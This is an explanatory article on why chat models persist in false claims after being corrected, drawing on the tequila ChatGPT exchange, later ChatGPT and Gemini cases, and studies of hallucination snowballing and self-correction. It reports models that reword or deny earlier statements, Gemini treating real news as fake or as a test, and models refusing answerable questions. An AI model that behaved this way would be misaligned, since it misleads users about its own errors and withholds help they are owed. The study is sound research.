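# Why chat models persist in wrong reasoning after a contradiction is pointed out

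## What the failure looks like

Chat models, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are language models trained to answer users in conversation. Sometimes a chat model draws a false conclusion, and a user points out that it conflicts with something else the model wrote. The model agrees that there is a conflict but rewords the conclusion instead of withdrawing it. Such a reply is a shallow repair. The correct fact is often already in the conversation, sometimes in the model's own words, which makes the repeated mistake puzzling.

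### The tequila conversation

One of the earliest and fullest examples dates from 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. Thomas Woodside, who works on AI safety, asked it for a good drink with beets in it and published the whole exchange. ChatGPT proposed a beet margarita made with cooked beets, half a cup of tequila, lime juice, honey and ice. When Woodside said he wanted no alcohol, ChatGPT replied that he could simply leave out the tequila, and gave a recipe with half a cup of orange juice in its place.

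Woodside asked about the juice, and ChatGPT explained, sensibly enough, that it stood in for the tequila. Why was it a good substitute? Because it "provides a similar level of sweetness and acidity". This is where the trouble starts. Nobody had told the model that tequila is about as sweet as orange juice. The answer looks as if the model worked it out backwards: the recipe contained the swap, the question presupposed a good reason for it, and a similar taste is the usual reason for swapping one ingredient for another. A statement of this sort is an inferred claim, one that the model derives from something it has already said and does not recall or get from the user. (Plenty of web pages do describe tequila as sweet, so recall may have helped, but a match with orange juice goes well beyond that.)

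Woodside then asked whether tequila is sweet, and ChatGPT said it typically isn't. When Woodside pointed to the earlier reply, ChatGPT apologised in case it had been "unclear" and compromised by saying that tequila is not a sweet drink but does add some sweetness to a mixture. Woodside asked how it can do that if it isn't sweet. ChatGPT answered that tequila has "a relatively low alcohol content and a relatively high sugar content" compared with other types of alcohol.

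Both claims are false. Tequila is usually about 40% alcohol, much like vodka or whisky, and plain tequila contains essentially no sugar. The model made these checkable errors about chemistry while defending a loose remark about taste.

When Woodside objected that tequila has no sugar, ChatGPT agreed and explained, broadly correctly, that production turns the inulin in the agave plant, a kind of sugar, into alcohol. But in the same reply it repeated that tequila has a relatively high sugar content, now attributing this to tequila having more water and flavour compounds than other spirits. Woodside asked whether the sweetness came from something other than sugar, and ChatGPT answered that it had not been referring to the sweetness of sugar. When Woodside quoted the phrase about sugar content back to it, ChatGPT replied, "I was not suggesting that tequila contains sugar."

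A drink without sugar can taste faintly sweet, so "not a sweet drink" and "adds a little sweetness" may both be true. But a drink with no sugar cannot have more sugar than other spirits. The final version keeps the wording of that claim but abandons its meaning by using "sugar content" to mean the amount of water.

A programmer who tried ChatGPT soon after its release had an exchange that ended like Woodside's. The programmer objected that an option ChatGPT had recommended for Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, did not exist. ChatGPT replied that the option had arrived in version 8.17.0, which did not exist at the time. When the programmer pointed this out, ChatGPT answered that it had mentioned the version because it was relevant to the question, and "did not intend to imply" that it existed.

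### Four steps that can fail separately

At least four things happen in the tequila conversation: the model infers a false claim, a conflict becomes apparent, the model attempts a repair, and it states the result with some degree of confidence. These steps can go wrong separately, and fixing one may not fix the others, so a single label such as "stubbornness" or "lying" doesn't cover the whole failure.

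The false inference would have been an ordinary mistake if the model had answered Woodside's objection with "I was wrong, tequila isn't sweet, the juice just replaces the liquid". ChatGPT could respond this way. OpenAI (2022) announced on release day that the dialogue format let ChatGPT "admit its mistakes", and another early user found it quite willing to do so near the start of a conversation, but less willing later.

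A model can miss a contradiction or concede one that isn't there. ChatGPT missed one when it said tequila was not typically sweet a few turns after matching it with orange juice, and Woodside had to connect the two statements. In the opposite case, a model may write that tequila is not a sweet drink but that some people taste sweetness in it. If a user called this a contradiction, the model's only error would be to apologize, because both statements can be true. Detection here covers only what appears in the text. A reader of transcripts cannot tell whether something inside a model registers an error that its reply does not mention.

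By the time of its reply about inulin, the model had stated the right fact, explained it decently, and agreed with the objection, so it didn't lack knowledge or need the conflict pointed out again. It failed only at the repair, the step from "tequila contains no sugar" to "so I should take back what I said about its sugar content".

ChatGPT's confidence was also poorly calibrated. It delivered each version of the tequila claim in the same even tone, including versions that contradicted each other, and apologized only for unclear wording. At another point it showed too little confidence. When Woodside asked midway through the conversation how the acidity of tequila compares with that of orange juice, ChatGPT declined to answer, claiming that it had no access to information about the pH of substances. Its training data very probably included the pH of orange juice many times. Here ChatGPT had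 no false claim about drinks to detect or repair, but it still misjudged what it could answer. OpenAI's launch post noted that training the model to be more cautious makes it decline questions it could answer correctly.

### What the model has to work with

Some machinery is necessary to see why these steps are harder than they look. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context*, a teaching page from the company that makes Claude, describes this as predicting the most likely next word. More exactly, the model gives every possible next token a probability, the software picks one, usually with some randomness, and the process starts again with that token added to the text. If *c* is everything the model has read so far and the reply consists of three tokens, then

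P(w₁, w₂, w₃ | c) = P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c, w₁) × P(w₃ | c, w₁, w₂).

The probability of each token after the first depends on the tokens the model has already produced. In the usual set-up, the model cannot delete a token, so it can correct a mistake only by writing more text. Because sampling is random, the same question asked twice can get two different answers.

A model's context is the text it uses to produce its next token. The model keeps no memory between messages. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for programmers, describes each request as "independent and stateless", and a conversation works only because each new message goes in with the earlier ones, including the model's own replies. Anthropic's *Context windows* counts even the reply in progress as part of the context, and each finished reply joins the input for the next turn.

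In the tequila denial, the conversation was short, so ChatGPT almost certainly still had its earlier sentence in the context, word for word, when Woodside quoted the phrase about sugar content. But it had no separate record of any intention behind that sentence. Its explanation of "what I meant" was therefore a new interpretation of the sentence, and could just as easily be wrong as right.

A model trained only to predict text does not behave like an assistant until further training, called post-training, shapes it into one. For ChatGPT, OpenAI started from a model in its GPT-3.5 series and had people write conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. It then had people rank alternative replies, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and used those predictions as the reward in further training. In the launch post, OpenAI acknowledged that there is "currently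 no source of truth" during this last stage. The reward was based on which replies people preferred, and people can rank a plausible reply highly even when it is false.

Developers train reasoning models, which came later, to write out extended working before they answer. This gives the models a chance to catch mistakes before the user sees them, but the working may not be available in later turns. According to the August 2025 version of Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, the company's system automatically removed earlier working from what the model saw in later turns. A model asked to defend its answer would then see the answer but not the steps that led to it. Practice differs between developers and has changed over time.

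"Confidence" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Stated confidence is the certainty expressed in the model's answer, whether as a percentage or through tone ("definitely", "I think"). Token probability is the probability the model assigns to a piece of text, and researchers often use it as a measure of internal confidence. The two can differ widely. Suppose a model is asked whether tequila is sweet, and it gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" 0.4 as the first word of its answer. It will begin with a flat "no" six times in ten and a flat "yes" the other four, and the user will see no sign either time that the probabilities were close. Token probability is also an imperfect measure of confidence in a claim, because it applies to a specific wording. "No sugar", "sugar-free" and "zero carbohydrates" make nearly the same claim, but its probability is split among them.

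Either kind of confidence can be well or badly calibrated. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the claims it holds with 70% confidence are right. Formally, P(correct | confidence = p) = p for each level p. Calibration is a property of many answers together, so one confident error can't show whether a model is well calibrated. A perfectly calibrated speaker who is 95% sure of each of a hundred claims should expect to be wrong about five of them.

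### Two later cases

The tequila model is long obsolete, but similar failures still occur. In September 2026, a video maker known as Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e appears in "seventeen". *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the exchange. The model answered three, spelled the word aloud with all four e's, and again said three. Husk objected repeatedly, but the model kept its answer. It eventually said "Alright", but when Husk asked whether that meant it agreed, it replied, "No, it's still three."

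As far as anyone could hear, the model never detected the contradiction, even though the evidence was in its own previous sentence. This is not strictly a shallow repair, because the model didn't concede a conflict or reword anything. Dellinger (2026) reported in *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker* that when the same voice model came out in July, Husk asked it the same question and got a different wrong answer, "two". So the model's September answer hardly came from a fixed false belief about the word.

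This reveals little about the best models of 2026. The voice had told Husk that it was running on GPT-6, then OpenAI's flagship, but an OpenAI employee replied publicly that it was running on an older model, GPT-Live-1. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes a design in which a fast model keeps the conversation going and can pass questions that need search or deeper reasoning to a stronger one in the background. In the video, the fast model passed nothing on. Husk asked why a user's objection would not trigger a second look by the stronger model, and the employee rightly conceded that this was a "good point". A user's objection is about the easiest sign of error for a system to get.

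The other case is from November 2025, when Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had a day's early access to Google's Gemini 3. Its training text ran only through 2024, according to BusinessGhana, and the model kept denying that the year was 2025. In Karpathy's account, quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, he supplied articles and images, and the model called them fakes, citing small details in the thumbnails as signs of AI generation. He had forgotten to turn on its search tool, and he suspected that he also had an early version with outdated instructions. With search on, Gemini conceded that its internal clock had been wrong and Karpathy had been right, and it apologised for "gaslighting" him.

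Gemini's position was wrong but coherent. If it is 2024, a newspaper dated November 2025 must be fake. Suppose, for illustration, that the model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the year being 2025. If it is 2025, any user could easily produce such articles; if it is 2024, perhaps one user in a hundred would forge them. After the model sees the articles, the odds for 2025 are 1 × 1 against 999 × 0.01, or about 1 to 10, so forgery is still more likely. More articles barely change the odds, because a user who forges one will forge ten. The starting probability is too low, because people always use a chat model after its training text ends, often by a year or more. The model should therefore expect the date to be later than anything in that text.

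The tequila replies, by contrast, were inconsistent under any premise, because "no sugar" and "a relatively high sugar content" cannot both be true. Gemini needed information from a source that its user did not control, and it corrected itself properly when it got some. ChatGPT could have corrected its error using only what was already in the conversation. The "seventeen" exchange is the same kind of failure as the tequila one, since the four e's had already been stated.

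*Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, from early 2026, gives examples in which Gemini's reasoning treated even search results as satire, simulation or a test. Asked who leads the US Department of War, the model decided in its reasoning that the news "screams alternate reality", then named the right person. The writer Alice Blair reported similar behaviour in November 2025 in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*. When Blair asked Gemini to edit a factual newsletter, its reasoning treated the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario", but its edits gave no hint of this. Blair also reported that Gemini often put the chance that it was in a simulated environment above 99%. A calibrated model would be wrong about such claims less than once in a hundred times.

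### What anecdotes can show

Each of these cases reached the public because it was strange or funny. Husk makes videos of voice models failing, and people have little reason to post a conversation in which a chat model accepts a correction and moves on. The cases therefore prove that the failure happens in public products under ordinary questioning, but not how often. Woodside's case is slightly better evidence of frequency because it came from the first conversation in which Woodside had seriously tried to get some use out of ChatGPT. Encountering the failure then would be a surprising coincidence if it had been very rare at the time, although Woodside might not have published a dull conversation.

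A single transcript is also weak evidence because a model's replies vary randomly. Another early user argued with ChatGPT over whether plasma is the most common state of matter in the universe. After one reply, none of the user's arguments changed ChatGPT's position. The user then regenerated that reply, and in the new branch ChatGPT agreed with the user. Measuring how often a model persists in an error therefore requires running the same conversation many times and counting the results.

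*Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reports related results from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the firm Artificial Analysis. Gemini 3 Pro got 53% of the questions right, the best score at the time. On the rest, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time and declined only 12%, so about four in ten of all its responses were wrong answers. GPT-5.1 gave a wrong answer to 51% of the questions it did not get right, and Claude 4.5 Haiku to 26%. Models of the same period therefore differed a great deal in how readily they gave a wrong answer instead of declining. All three models are now old, and the test does not challenge their answers, so the results are evidence about confidence but not about whether models correct a mistake once it is pointed out.

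Researchers have offered five main explanations for the failure, and more than one may be true. Once a model has written a false statement, it may be more likely to write others that support it. A model may be able to correct itself but have nothing to trigger the correction, since models fix errors in a user's message that they leave in their own. Self-correction may consist mostly of familiar phrases of apology and revision, with little checking behind them. Post-training may cause the failure if the people and tests that score a model's answers give higher scores to confident replies than to admissions of error. Or the failure may not be unique to machines, because people also defend what they have said with reasons they make up afterwards and sincerely believe.

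## The view that a model is bound by what it has already said

Once ChatGPT had written that tequila has a relatively high sugar content, that sentence was part of the context for every word that followed. A language model continues its context plausibly, based on the text it learned from, and in that text people who make a claim usually explain it or build on it rather than take it back two sentences later. The most likely continuation of a false statement is therefore more text that agrees with it. If this is right, a model can persist in an error even when it has all the relevant facts, because a true sentence would fit badly with the sentences before it.

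Researchers call the result snowballing, meaning that an early false statement makes later false statements in the same text more likely. This can be tested by checking whether a model supports an earlier mistake with false claims that it would reject if asked about them separately.

### Answers that come before reasons

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named the idea in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* and tested this prediction on ChatGPT and GPT-4. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. In the first, they asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and every number was. In the second, they asked whether a given US state had ever had a senator who attended a given college, and the answer was always no. In the third, they listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one particular city to another, which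 was never possible.

The researchers expected a model to get such questions wrong if it answered first and explained afterwards. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps before producing each token. Unless some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are false, that is too few to test large numbers for primality or trace routes through large maps. A model can get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps, but these models rarely did. GPT-4 opened with "yes" or "no" 95.67% of the time and ChatGPT 98.40%. The models therefore usually gave an answer before they could work it out, and the explanation had to follow from that answer.

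ChatGPT got 60% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 got 83% wrong, and both gave a justification for each wrong answer. The researchers then asked the same model, in a new conversation, about the false claim in each justification. On average across the three sets, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false claims as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. ChatGPT's rate ranged from 37% on the prime numbers to 97% on the flights.

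When asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 said no and claimed that 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is 9685, and the error is visible without multiplying because every multiple of 745 ends in 0 or 5. Asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly said that it is not. Its first mistake was the opening "no". To explain that answer, it needed to name two factors, and any two would have been wrong because 9677 is prime.

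A weakness of the design is that every number was prime, so a model that tended to answer "no" would get the whole set wrong without guessing. GPT-4 seems to have had a similar tendency when the researchers repeated the test in March 2024, because it called 98.8% of the primes composite. The follow-up question has the same flaw, as the right answer to "Is 9677 divisible by 13?" is also "no". But a tendency to say "no" cannot explain the results on the other two sets. There the models wrongly answered "yes" to the main question, invented a flight or a senator's education to support it, and then correctly answered "no" when asked about the invented detail. The central finding therefore holds up, although the error rates are a poor guide to how these models did on ordinary questions.

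If early commitment causes the errors, reasoning before answering should prevent most of them. On these questions, adding "Let's think step by step" cut ChatGPT's error rate from 60% to 9% and GPT-4's from 83% to 4%. However, some mistakes appeared in the reasoning instead. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that there were three options from a city that had only two outgoing flights. It then made up a third flight to match that count and chose it in the next step.

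The conference version of the paper, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024), added harder questions that combined three problems into one, such as asking which of three numbers were not prime. The step-by-step instruction was no longer enough for these. The models got more than half wrong, and over 65% of the wrong answers rested on a claim that the model could reject when asked about it separately. A third model, LLaMA2-70B-chat, recognised 94% of its false claims on the original questions. Neither more random sampling nor beam search helped. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations and picks the one with the highest overall probability. This should let a model abandon a bad opening, but LLaMA's average error rate stayed at 67%.

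In the same version, Zhang and colleagues suggested that models double down because their training text rarely shows a writer making an error, noticing it and turning back. A person may make and fix several mistakes while drafting, but the published text contains only the final draft. Models also learn to continue text that people wrote, then have to continue their own, mistakes included. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Zhang and colleagues proposed training models on examples of backtracking and on reasoning that comes before the answer. Developers of reasoning models have since done much of the latter, so the 2023 figures describe models that answered at once.

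### How one false claim affects the next

Zhang's questions were designed to make a model commit to an answer too early. Most answers contain many claims, and a false one may affect what follows even when the question isn't designed to cause an early mistake. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for this effect in long factual answers from three families of open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. For most of the analysis, a Claude model with web search split each answer into individual claims and labelled each as supported or not.

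Chakrabarti's explanation begins with a comparison between the model and a stronger reference model, usually the largest in the same family. Both read the same text so far, and both give every possible next token *x* a probability. Their disagreement about that token is

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x),

where p_M is the model's probability and p_O the reference's. It is zero where they agree and positive where the model rates the token more highly than the reference does. Now average over the tokens that the model might write, each weighted by p_M. As with any quantity, the mean of the square is the square of the mean plus the variance:

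E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var[δ].

The first term is squared bias, which measures how far the model departs from the reference on average. E[δ] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. Chakrabarti calls the second term risk. It is large when the disagreement varies a lot between candidate tokens, so that much depends on which one the software draws.

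Suppose a model is about to write a year, and gives 1953 a probability of 0.9 and 1957 a probability of 0.1. If the reference gives the same probabilities, δ is zero for both years, and so is the variance. If the reference instead gives each year 0.5, δ is 0.59 for 1953 and −1.61 for 1957, with a mean of 0.37. The mean square is 0.57, which splits into 0.14 of squared bias and 0.43 of variance.

The model's uncertainty is the same in both cases because its probabilities haven't changed. Researchers measure this uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The entropy is 0.33 in both cases, but the variance is zero in one and 0.43 in the other. The variance therefore can't be calculated from the model's entropy alone. That would also require the reference's probabilities, which the model doesn't have. The bias depends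 on the reference too, but the formula for the bias includes the model's entropy.

This argument is correct but narrower than it may sound. It applies to any quantity defined by a second model's probabilities. The algebra also covers only the model's output probabilities, so it does not rule out some other sign of the error in the model's internal activity.

Until the model samples the next token, several continuations are possible, some better than others. The sampled token then stays in the context, and every later token builds on it. Chakrabarti describes this as writing turning risk into bias. At the first unsupported claim in an answer, the entropy and the spread of disagreement (the square root of the variance) both jumped. In four of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, entropy fell halfway back in less than one token, so the model's probabilities looked confident again almost at once. The spread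 took 3.4 to 4.6 tokens to fall halfway back.

Four tokens is only about three words, though. In the 8-billion-parameter model, both measures then settled about a tenth above their earlier level, so the lingering spread can hardly explain a false claim two sentences later. Chakrabarti also measured semantic entropy, which covers more of the answer. This method detects errors by sampling many answers to the same question and measuring how far they differ in meaning. Semantic entropy was about 30% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a run. The model therefore looked more certain of the later claims, which were nearly four times as common as the first ones.

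Chakrabarti then measured how much more often a claim was false after a false claim than after a true one. In answers that mixed true and false claims, Qwen3-0.6B got 74% of claims wrong after a true one and 80% after a false one, a relative risk of 1.08. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 29% and 50%, a relative risk of 1.71. The relative risk rose with model size, and the two sizes in between had values of 1.40 and 1.54.

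The relative risk for the smallest model could not exceed 1.35, because 74% of its claims were false to begin with. Odds ratios have no such ceiling. The same percentages imply that a false claim multiplied the odds of another by about 1.4 in the smallest model and by 2.3, 2.3 and 2.4 in the larger ones. The effect is clear at every size, but nearly all of the increase comes between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters.

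False claims might also cluster because some parts of a topic are better documented than others. In a biography of someone with a well-documented career and an obscure childhood, claims about the childhood will tend to be wrong together, whether or not any of them influences the others. Restricting the comparison to mixed answers removes the topics on which a model has no information, but it does not remove these differences within a single answer.

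To test for a cause, Chakrabarti changed the models' probabilities as they wrote. The reference model ran alongside, and wherever it gave a high probability to a token that the smaller model rated too low, the software adjusted the smaller model's next few choices. The adjustment made extreme disagreements less likely in both directions but kept the average disagreement the same, to avoid giving the smaller model the reference model's answer. This removed 35 to 74% of the later false claims across six models. In Qwen3-8B, the false share of the remaining claims fell from 35% to 13%. Increasing the variance of the disagreement instead had little or no benefit in the four models where the software could do it properly.

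These are best-case figures, and Chakrabarti calls them a ceiling. Chakrabarti picked the best setting for each model after seeing the results, four of the six models had only about 20 answers each, and the method needs a stronger model at every step. The adjustment was also applied to 16 to 48 tokens per answer, so it may have improved many claims individually without stopping one false claim from leading to the next. A second version acted only between two consecutive false claims and prevented 21 to 60% of the second ones. But Chakrabarti had selected pairs in which the second claim was false, so almost any disturbance that made the model generate those claims again would have made some of them true.

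Planting an error is a cleaner test, because the experimenter decides where the false statement goes. *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) did this with models that answer questions about images. When the earlier conversation contained false statements, the performance of open models fell by at least 31%, and the models made claims they would not otherwise have made, even though they had access to the image throughout. *MM-Snowball* (2026) describes the same tendency in longer conversations about images, where models treat their earlier answers as true.

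Errors can also become harder to detect as they pass between models. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed false statements through a chain of four AI agents, each handling a separate stage. The statements were first presented as raw facts that anyone could check and ended up as approved conclusions in a finished text. GPT-4o's rate of detecting the errors fell by 21 percentage points along the way.

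### Are bigger models less reliable?

Chakrabarti's abstract opens with "Bigger language models are less reliable." The evidence is the rate at which answers get worse from beginning to end. The six Qwen3 models compare as follows on FActScore, a test that asks for biographies and checks each claim in them. The final share of false claims is the starting share increased by the relative rise.

| Parameters | False at the start | Relative rise | False at the end | Rise in percentage points |
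|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 97.0% | 1.6% | 99% | 2 |
| 1.7 billion | 90.1% | 5.8% | 95% | 5 |
| 4 billion | 66.5% | 38.7% | 92% | 26 |
| 8 billion | 42.4% | 63.2% | 69% | 27 |
| 14 billion | 15.8% | 127.2% | 36% | 20 |
| 32 billion | 13.8% | 229.6% | 45% | 32 |

The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, does lose accuracy fastest. Its share of false claims rises from 13.8% in the first sentence of a biography to about 45% in the last. The smallest model's share barely changes, but it starts at 97% and has little room to rise. Even in the last sentence, the largest model is more accurate than the smallest.

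Much of the growth in the relative figures comes from dividing by a smaller starting number. From 4 to 32 billion parameters, the relative rise grows almost sixfold, while the rise in percentage points stays between 20 and 32. Chakrabarti also fitted a statistical model that avoids this division and found that answers still get worse as they go on at nearly every model size. But on biographies, the slopes don't increase steadily from 4 billion parameters upwards.

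Two results support the headline more. The 32-billion-parameter model ends with more false claims than the 14-billion one, though the margins of error overlap. On WildHallucinations, a set of subjects taken from real conversations with chatbots, the largest Qwen3 model goes from 45% false claims to about 85%, losing most of its lead over the smallest, which ends at 92%. It is fair to say that bigger models lose more of their accuracy over a long answer, but not that they are "less reliable", if that means a user should expect more errors from them.

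Even the narrower statement may not be entirely about snowballing. People tend to put the best-known facts first in a biography, and a model that has learned from biographies will probably do the same. Later claims would then be harder, and a large model's accuracy would drop more because it gets the easy early ones right.

The results also provide little direct evidence about current chat models. The largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters, all the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, and Chakrabarti notes that the study doesn't cover dialogue. The "bias" and "risk" are distances from another model, which makes errors of its own. Chakrabarti checked one part of the analysis, on how quickly entropy and disagreement subside, against DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model from a different company, and found broadly the same pattern. Claude assigned the true and false labels,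 and no person had checked a sample of them.

### When the model can see its own answer

The argument from context doesn't settle whether a model's reply should fit its earlier answer or the user's objection. Both are in the context, and "You're right, I made a mistake" is an ordinary way to continue after an objection. To find out how much weight a model gives its earlier answer, one needs to compare its replies with and without that answer in the context.

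A language model has no memory of its earlier answer beyond the context, so researchers can make it forget the answer by removing it, which they cannot do with a person. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) used this to test several models, chiefly Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then chose again with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". For the second choice, it also received advice that agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank. The advice supposedly came from another model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%.

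Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. Some of the changes in the hidden condition are due to chance, because the model samples afresh each time. But when the answer was visible and the advice was blank, Gemma never changed its answer. Its confidence, measured by token probability, rose well above what the evidence justified, even though it had received no new information.

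To test whether the model relied on the text in front of it because recalling latitudes from training is harder, the researchers invented cities and put all their latitudes in the context. This made the answer and the evidence equally available. The rates still differed, at 17.2% with the answer visible and 33.2% with it hidden.

The model might also have just copied its earlier answer without processing the question again. To test this, the researchers used a task that Gemma always gets right, picking the even number out of two, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Averaged over all the kinds of advice, Gemma changed the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its own right answer only 8.8% of the time. It must have processed the question again to treat them so differently. Still, the result is a small example of snowballing, because Gemma kept the wrong answer about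 a quarter of the time on a task it otherwise always gets right.

The most informative control changed only the label on the visible answer, attributing it to a different model. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time, against 31.3% when the answer was hidden, so the bias disappeared. This contradicts the simplest version of the view, in which any text in the context makes a consistent continuation more likely, whoever wrote it. A better version is that models have learned to imitate people, who stay consistent with their own statements much more than with other people's, and so models treat their own turns differently.

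Other studies also support this view. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and Von Der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that six open models assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answer than to an identical answer from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence without retraining. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* adapted psychological tests for 19 models and found that the models may favour their earlier choices when judging options.

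Kumaran's team also found something that looks like the opposite of stubbornness. Gemma gave contrary advice far too much weight. With its first answer hidden, its confidence in that answer fell 2.58 times as far as probability theory warrants, whereas agreement moved it by roughly the right amount. Suppose the model is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other one. The correct new confidence is

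(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%,

a drop of 17 points, which is not enough to justify switching. A drop 2.58 times as large would leave the model at about 37%, and it would switch. Gemma even tended to give way to an adviser with 50% accuracy, no better than a coin toss, unless it had been at least 77% confident to start with.

Showing the model its first answer offset much of this. When given contrary advice, Gemma switched 85.0% of the time with its first answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. GPT-4o and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview also kept to their answers when those were visible. Contradicting a model therefore creates pressure both to agree with the objection and to stay consistent with its earlier answer.

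In a test with two options, the model's answer can reflect only one of the two pressures. In conversation its reply can reflect both, because the model can tell the user "You are correct" and then keep the claim under a new meaning. A model under both pressures at once would be expected to produce this kind of shallow repair. This is an extrapolation from multiple-choice questions, and Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether their account extends to free-form conversation. But it explains the mixture of apology and persistence in the tequila replies better than consistency alone.

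### How much can depend on one reply

Early users of ChatGPT noticed that the course of a conversation could depend on a single randomly sampled reply. In the dispute over plasma, ChatGPT refused to change its position once it had argued for it. After the user regenerated that reply, ChatGPT did concede, though it first raised two further objections, that the universe isn't made entirely of plasma and that it also contains invisible matter.

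The two conversations used the same model and were identical up to the regenerated reply, so a fixed belief about plasma can't explain why the model conceded in one and not the other. More likely, it went on to defend whichever reply it had happened to sample. But the user's later messages also differed between the two conversations, and one of them may just have been more persuasive.

Another user asked, "Can you lie or tell me who the first US president was?" ChatGPT was presumably trained to deny that it can lie, and it extended the denial to the other half of the question, replying that it could not name the first president because it had no access to new information. It then correctly named the sixteenth and second presidents, but when asked again about the first, it answered that, as it had mentioned earlier, it was unable to say. In a separate attempt at much the same question, ChatGPT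 first replied that it could not answer historical questions in general, and then refused all of them. It had learned the same history both times, but how much of it the user could get depended on the wording of the first refusal.

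## The view that models can correct themselves but are not triggered to

Some researchers think that chat models often fail to correct their mistakes even though they have the knowledge to do so, much as ChatGPT did in its answers about the first US president. On this view, a model would correct the same mistake in a user's message, but nothing in its own reply prompts it to check.

A small change to the prompt or the training might be enough if a model can recognise its errors but isn't triggered to correct them, whereas a model that can't recognise them needs to be replaced with a better one. To tell which is the case, researchers first need to know what errors a model can detect when asked to look for them.

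### Finding a contradiction when asked

Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, tested this on four models of the time. They had a model write a short encyclopaedia-style description, then went through it sentence by sentence. For each sentence they kept the text before it, removed one detail and asked the same model to supply that detail again. In one description, the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on 15 August 1955. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to fill in the birth date again, it wrote 1960. (The right year is 1957.)

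This method produced a contradiction for 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences. The rates for the other models ranged from 15.7% for GPT-4 to 22.9% for Vicuna-13B, a small open model. These rates measure how often a model contradicts itself when it has to produce the same detail twice, which is a good sign that it is guessing. They don't measure how often sentences within a reply contradict each other, because the second version never appeared in the description. In 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictory pairs, both versions were false.

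The researchers then showed ChatGPT both sentences and asked it to explain whether they contradicted each other, then answer yes or no. It caught 83% of its own contradictions, and 84% of the pairs it flagged were real contradictions. F1, a score that combines these two rates, was about 80% or slightly higher whichever model had written the text. The researchers then told ChatGPT to remove the conflicting information, and it shortened the Freeman sentence to say only that he was born in the United States. Several rounds of this removed 89.5% of the contradictions in ChatGPT's descriptions.

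The ChatGPT version in this study dates from March 2023, about three months after the tequila conversation. This time it compared two of its own statements and gave up the part that could not be right, which it had failed to do in the earlier conversation. But someone else had put the two statements side by side and asked the question.

Mistakes in a chain of reasoning are harder to find. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for simple puzzles, and asked five models to name the first step with a mistake. GPT-4 did best, correctly naming it 52.87% of the time. The mistakes were fairly obvious to people, and those with no special training agreed almost perfectly on where they were. In one solution, for example, PaLM 2 was sorting four words alphabetically and left out "hypochlorite"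 halfway through.

Tyen and colleagues then tested correction separately. They deleted the first faulty step and everything after it, had PaLM 2 write a different step, and let it continue. Depending on the puzzle, 18 to 44% of the solutions with wrong answers now reached the right one. When PaLM 2 restarted from a random step instead, only 5 to 22% did. The researchers concluded that models mainly struggle to find mistakes and can correct them when given their location.

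I would put less weight on the second half of that conclusion.

The researchers removed the faulty step from PaLM 2's context, so the model never had to correct a visible mistake. Removing an early error also prevents snowballing, so the result fits that explanation equally well. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, a 2026 study, reports that better error detection does not always lead to more correction. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors and corrected 26.8%, while a Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%.

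Detection has improved greatly since 2023, mainly in reasoning models. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models contradictory statements about the relative positions of objects, and the models could either work out a relation or point out the inconsistency. GPT-4o pointed it out 15% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 58% and OpenAI's o4-mini 99%. Many models still struggled to locate an exact error. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found this with students' solutions, even when the models had a correct solution for comparison.

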